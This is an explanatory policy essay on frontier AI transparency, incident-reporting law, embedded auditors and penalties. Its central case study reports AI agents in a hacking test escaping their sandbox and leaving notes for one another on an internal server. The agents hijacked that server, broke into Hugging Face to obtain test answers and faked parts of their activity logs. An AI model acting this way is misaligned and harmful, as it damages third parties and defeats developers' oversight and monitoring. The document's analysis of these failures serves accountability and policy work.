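Publishing some information would help attackers. A full account of how testers beat a filter would let attackers do the same, and an example question about weapons can reveal which laboratory step matters. STREAM proposes blacking out such details, showing them to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen and every laboratory step from a question, but still give most of what a reader needs by stating the type of task and that the question is of about average difficulty.

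Tiered access extends the same idea to whole reports, so that the public, outside reviewers and regulators each see a different amount. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it used a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they have to trust METR.

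Developers can easily abuse redaction if they don't have to justify it. SB 53 allows them to remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

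Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each redaction that its policy now requires it to disclose. Its first risk report, which predates that rule, has an appendix listed in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it was about. For its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked internal and external reviewers to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. But outside review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory only past a capability threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar".

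Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out most of what is missing. A company may fairly hide its training methods, but a rival would gain almost nothing from a confidence interval or the number of questions in a test. Reed and colleagues' results support this. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion at least partly, so a leading developer had already decided that it could publish that kind of detail.

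Few people will read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A short summary helps if it includes the bad news. When OpenAI released Astra, it put a seven-point overview in front of the full system card, and the fifth point was that OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Summaries need checking too. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because its summary rated alignment risk as "low" while the section it summarised rated it as "very low", so anyone who had read only the summary had the wrong rating (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that about seven weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither label has a number attached, so readers can't tell whether the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold.

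System cards also don't cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic's August report disclosed one, called Model 2, which staff were using heavily for coding and other work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He also criticised the delay, because Anthropic's report came out in mid-August but covered events only up to 15 July. At the pace METR measured, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month.

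Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

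## Reporting incidents: the rules and the OpenAI–Hugging Face case

Incident reports cover what went wrong with a model, including problems nobody thought to test for, while system cards and risk assessments set out what the developer expects from it. The developer usually learns of incidents first and may prefer to keep them quiet for fear of lawsuits or alarming customers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* presents reporting as a way for the government to monitor whether frontier models develop abilities that threaten the public.

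A reporting system has five steps. The developer detects an event, decides whether it fits the legal definition, and notifies the authorities and anyone harmed. Investigators then work out the cause, and someone shares the lessons with other companies that could make the same mistake. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, much of the trouble came from the second step, classifying the event, first inside OpenAI and then under California law.

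### What counts, how soon and who hears about it

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. They work at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. The definition has four categories:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
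- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deadlines differ between the states, and the EU's Code of Practice uses a broader list of events.

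| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four categories | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours after the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
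| EU Code of Practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police.

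*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Under both PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the reporting period begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which may be days before it is sure. Neither law applied in July 2026, because both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 only on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

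A report under SB 53 can be very short. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It turned off some of their usual safeguards and ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were looking for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

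Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software |
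| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices both the notes and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server crashes, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
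| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, another research group, publish a separate review |

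METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

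People at OpenAI saw the notes in May, and the June alert led staff to the right test. But the leaders who handled the July server crash did not know about the notes or did not understand their significance, so they treated the crash as a security fault to repair. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI still did not know that its own models had carried out the attack, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

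The public account also came in stages. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack and the models involved but did not mention the warning signs of May and June. Three days later Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The August report supplied many of these details. It conceded that early signals "could have" triggered a faster response, while OpenAI's summary of the same day used the stronger "should have".

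That report contains lessons other developers can use, such as checking whether a test includes impossible tasks and giving agents a safe way to stop. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running the system on these tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

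### Did any law require a report?

Only the fourth category of the states' definition, deception, could apply to this attack. Hugging Face's systems suffered real damage, but nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The second requires harm on the law's catastrophic scale, and the damage was far smaller than that. Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the deception category applied using the facts known in July, and later findings have added evidence for and against.

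| Element | Case for a duty to report | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers; METR later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs | Agents used every available means to finish a task, which is not the same as deceiving anyone |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got round the controls that kept them off the internet | Faked logs may have served some other purpose |
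| This was outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not deception or an attack on a real company | It happened during a hacking test with safeguards deliberately switched off |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the routes to catastrophe that the law names | Financial harm was limited, nobody was hurt, and mass casualties remained a distant prospect |

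Arnold and Llerena wrote before METR's review, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that Mission Local describes strengthen the case for deception, but Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but this does not by itself show that they tried to conceal it.

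SB 53's evaluation exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to defeat its controls. A hacking test does not fit that description merely because the model hacks. The exclusion also would not cover any of the events of May that took place in ordinary training runs.

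Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest element. Agents that can take over a technology company's servers could presumably do great damage to a hospital network or a payment system. But one could make the same argument about almost any improvement in hacking ability, and the legislature can't have meant to make every such improvement reportable.

California's emergency services office took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. METR published its finding about the logs 16 days after the hearing.

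Because the event must meet every element, a duty to report can be unlikely even when each element is more likely than not to be met. Suppose a company's lawyer gives each of the three most disputed elements (deception, the evaluation exclusion and catastrophic risk) a 60% chance of being met. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The lawyer could reasonably advise against filing.

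By contrast, OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Whether that duty applied is arguable, because the research model was never on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. Either way, the Commission could not yet have enforced the duty in July.

### Injury comes too late

Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports should cover events likely to change what officials understand about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed security control, rather than events a government would learn about anyway, such as an AI model contributing to 50 deaths. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when they caused no harm.

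If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first category of the present rule would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. That harm could happen years later, or in a way that nobody could trace. New York's earlier version of the RAISE Act listed theft and escape of weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use, according to National Law Review. The state replaced that list with California's definition in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

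The state laws also make the developer judge the danger before anyone else has seen the evidence. To decide whether an event shows greater catastrophic risk, a company has to know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI needed five weeks to publish much of this. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require such information before a company reports, because reporting exists to produce it.

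SB 53 in principle covers models that a company uses only internally, because it defines a frontier model by computing power and not by whether it has been released. But outsiders rarely see such models misbehave. Hugging Face noticed this attack because it was the victim, and it could not have seen the notes in May or the takeover of OpenAI's server in June.

The summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to California may not fill this gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements for those assessments, a company has a reason to do them badly or skip them. SB 53 allows the emergency services office to pass incident reports to the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries, which may contain the first sign of a dangerous unreleased model.

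### A narrow duty or protected near-miss reports

A reporting system can require reports of a few grave events and punish companies that fail to file them, as California's law does. Or it can collect many reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and protect those who send them. American aviation has long done this with confidential reports from pilots and others. For AI, the agency might keep the company's name confidential and be barred from using the report itself to punish the company. Prosecutors could still act on evidence from elsewhere.

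On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law, SB 53, to models in training or evaluation and to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

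The table applies each design to what people at OpenAI knew at the time. The last column shows when a report would have been due if the event had been reportable.

| What people at OpenAI knew | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Broad near-miss rule | Due after 72 hours / 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Yes | 29 May / 10 June |
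| 27 June: agents were probing the internal network | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Yes | 30 June / 12 July |
| 5 July: someone had taken over an internal server | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes | 8 July / 20 July |
| 20 July: agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Disputed; the state thought not | Yes | Yes | 23 July / 4 August |

OpenAI's proposal would have covered the break-in. It might also have covered the events of May, when agents were already using Hugging Face login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. It probably would not have covered the takeover of OpenAI's server, because that server did not belong to a third party.

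A broad rule with a 72-hour deadline would have required three reports before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. With California's 15-day deadline, only the May report would have been due by then. That deadline seems slow when agents can break into a company within days.

An early report could have prevented the attack only if an official had read it, recognised the pattern and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests. The better argument for near-miss reporting is that other companies could have learned from it. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. A general warning in June that agents were communicating through shared servers could have led both companies to check their own systems. The warning would not have needed to reveal the flaw the agents had used.

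A broad rule also depends on someone inside the company recognising a near miss. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would probably not have reported it, so it helps if individual employees can report too. The team that saw the notes in May could then have told an outside agency even if its managers were not interested.

The main drawback is the number of reports. Models try to cheat on difficult tests fairly often, and most attempts are harmless. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a month and agents tried to get round a restriction in one of every 1,000, it would have 1,000 events to report, too many for a small state office to investigate. Companies could send monthly counts of familiar kinds of cheating, and individual reports only when an agent did something new or crossed a boundary that was supposed to hold. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar ways to reduce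 the work, including combined, anonymised reports and a brief first notice, with details to follow once the company has contained the problem.

Protection also has a drawback, because a company might report a serious failure mainly to make it harder to punish. But without protection, the most open company takes the greatest legal risk. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI had published a detailed account of its missed warnings less than three months earlier.

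The two designs can work together. A short, protected report would be enough for most near misses, while deaths, stolen weights and attacks on outsiders would require a full report and an investigation. Hugging Face would have needed prompt notice under either design, because its staff had to know which passwords and keys to replace.

### What California will publish

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The original incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

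Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier developers. Readers may guess which company was involved if the office describes an incident in any detail, but they will learn little about causes if it publishes only the number of incidents.

A total of zero would be even harder to interpret, because readers could not tell whether developers had no critical incidents, had incidents that fell outside the definition, or had failed to report them. The office has already concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, so its first report could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

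California's technology department must also recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by the same date. The law lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for review, but not "critical safety incident".

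## Outside assessors, whistleblowers and enforcement

Developers write their own incident reports, system cards and risk reports. To check these documents, an outsider needs evidence that the company has not published. The company may give an assessor access to it, an employee may volunteer it, or a prosecutor may demand it.

### What an assessor can find

In a third-party assessment, people not employed by a developer examine its models or practices. Until recently, this mostly meant testing a finished model shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it and how staff respond to warnings. Pre-release tests would have missed the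 research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
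|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of tests, plus some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with deeper model access, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
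| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and software by several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

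At the lowest level, the auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. For example, after three weeks it might report that it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and read its decision records to see whether the company followed its release rules.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. Cost is a weak reason to avoid the second level. A company large enough to need a safety framework under California's SB 53 earns more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million audit would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

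Companies have reason to worry about security, because an assessor with access to their secrets also becomes a target. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Anthropic's assessors and OpenAI's

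In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

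| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | Set topics for each assessor |
| Access | Internal tools, with company equipment and office space | Selected models, records and tests. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews for METR's first big assessment | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
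| Veto over publication | None | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected important findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

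*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the team's working conditions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but it gives METR more access and broader publication rights than its other evaluators.

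According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

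But none of this amounts to the access Altman promised, and Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

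The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that the model regularly deceived its overseers, the finding would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not publish it.

OpenAI's terms for assessors have improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Under Apollo's new terms, OpenAI can still remove evidence, but it cannot suppress a conclusion simply because the company dislikes it.

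### What the public gets to see

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

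METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is close to AAL-2 in its duration, interviews and use of internal data, although it covered one question and not the whole company. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

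Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very useful to a rival. Even so, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to hide bad news, but it makes METR's independence much more important.

An earlier case shows what an assessor with access to the full text can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's threshold for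 automated research depends on a doubling, so the public wording was much more reassuring than the evidence justified.

### After a bad finding

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the report "does not adequately support its conclusion", because the staff survey behind it was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported that conclusion.

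METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original criticism alongside an updated review. No rule required Anthropic to withdraw the model or redo the survey, and METR could not force it to. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank.

A bad finding can still have consequences if it reaches someone with authority. Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive full audit reports even when the public gets a redacted version. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, which would give auditors an incentive to catch obvious problems.

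### How independent are they?

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, so regulators restrict other conflicts of interest. American rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client or auditing their own work. The lead partner must leave a listed company's audit after five years, and members of the audit team must normally wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the company.

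METR does well on financial independence. Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, though it gave METR free use of its models. METR also reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

METR does worse on personal ties. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that comparable ties would probably disqualify an accountant. In partial defence, METR could say that few people can assess frontier models and many of them know one another. But it could still keep staff with close ties off the relevant assessments, as an accounting firm would.

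Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic granted METR's access and can take it away. Doing so would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but an assessor who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften a report.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, takes no payment from the company, which covers only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, partly to screen for conflicts of interest. This approval is a sensible security check, but in financial auditing it would be odd for a client to decide which auditors are independent enough.

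Apollo Research has a mild self-review problem. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine controls. Because Apollo tested the earlier methods but didn't design them, it has less of its own work to defend than an accountant auditing books they prepared.

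Goodfire is much less like an auditor. Its main task is to help OpenAI debug and improve its models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In a financial audit, a potential takeover by the client would be an obvious conflict of interest. Goodfire's safety work may be excellent, but it doesn't count as independent verification.

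OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues would go further by adding standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient. For AAL-3 audits, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know things that an assessor would not think to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter.

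The law protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill covered employees more generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but amendments late in the 2025 session narrowed the group. Critics object that the people who first see a problem may not be responsible for safety.

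The Hugging Face case illustrates the objection. If the engineer who maintained OpenAI's internal software server had noticed the notes that agents left there in May 2026, a court might well decide that the engineer was not a covered employee, although a colleague on the safety team who read the same notes would be.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But the notes from May probably didn't break any law, so the engineer would need protection for reporting a danger, and the late amendments restricted that protection.

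SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. An embedded assessor from METR or Apollo is none of these, so an employee who confides in one can't rely on SB 53's special protection, even though the assessor may be the outsider best able to understand the problem.

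### Penalties

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only from a large developer. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after amendments cut those limits from $10 million and $30 million. Illinois requires third-party audits, which give the state a better chance of learning about violations.

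The EU can impose far larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. A company can be fined just for refusing to supply information or give access to its model.

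Whether a fine deters depends on its size and on the chance that someone detects the breach. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could release a model a month earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires. The extra month is worth $50 million in profit, and there is a 20% chance that the authorities find out. If they then impose the maximum fine:

expected fine = 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

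The company comes out $49.8 million ahead on average.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% detection | Chance of detection needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $200,000 | Impossible |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | $600,000 | Impossible |
| EU: 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million | $60 million | 16.7% |

Better detection would not make the American fines large enough to deter a breach. Even if whistleblowers and assessors exposed every breach, a $1 million fine would be only a fiftieth of the gain. Any company large enough to face SB 53's penalty has revenue of more than $1 million a day.

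The state could claim several violations, for example if the company skipped the test, misdescribed it in public and failed to report an incident. But with a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine would reach $50 million only if there were 250 violations, each with the maximum penalty. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The fines are better suited to duties that cost little to meet. If filing an incident report costs $20,000 in staff time, an expected fine of $200,000 is a good reason to file, provided the report does not expose the company to a lawsuit. SB 53's penalties may therefore get companies to publish documents and file forms, but they provide little financial reason to delay a valuable release.

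### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first prominent allegation that a developer had breached SB 53. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model as well as misuse by customers.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and its tests had not shown the second ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

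The allegation is hard to settle from outside. An assessor with internal access could check how autonomous the model was, but would still have to decide which reading of the framework was right. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so The Midas Project can't ask a court to decide under that law.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance law. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither requires an event to meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

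The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and deceived the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

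OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

The figure of 80, even if accurate, is hard to interpret. It could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as agents that broke into another company. A developer that monitors its models closely will also count more incidents than one that rarely checks. Without descriptions of the incidents, readers can't tell from the number whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its competitors. The state says OpenAI refused to give it this kind of detail.

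The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants the judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and restore money that others lost. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fine. The case may also force OpenAI to produce documents that the subpoenas did not yield.

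### Auditors by law

Three weeks later, on 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1, a bill that would make inside access compulsory. It would station independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Bonta's office is one of the bill's sponsors.

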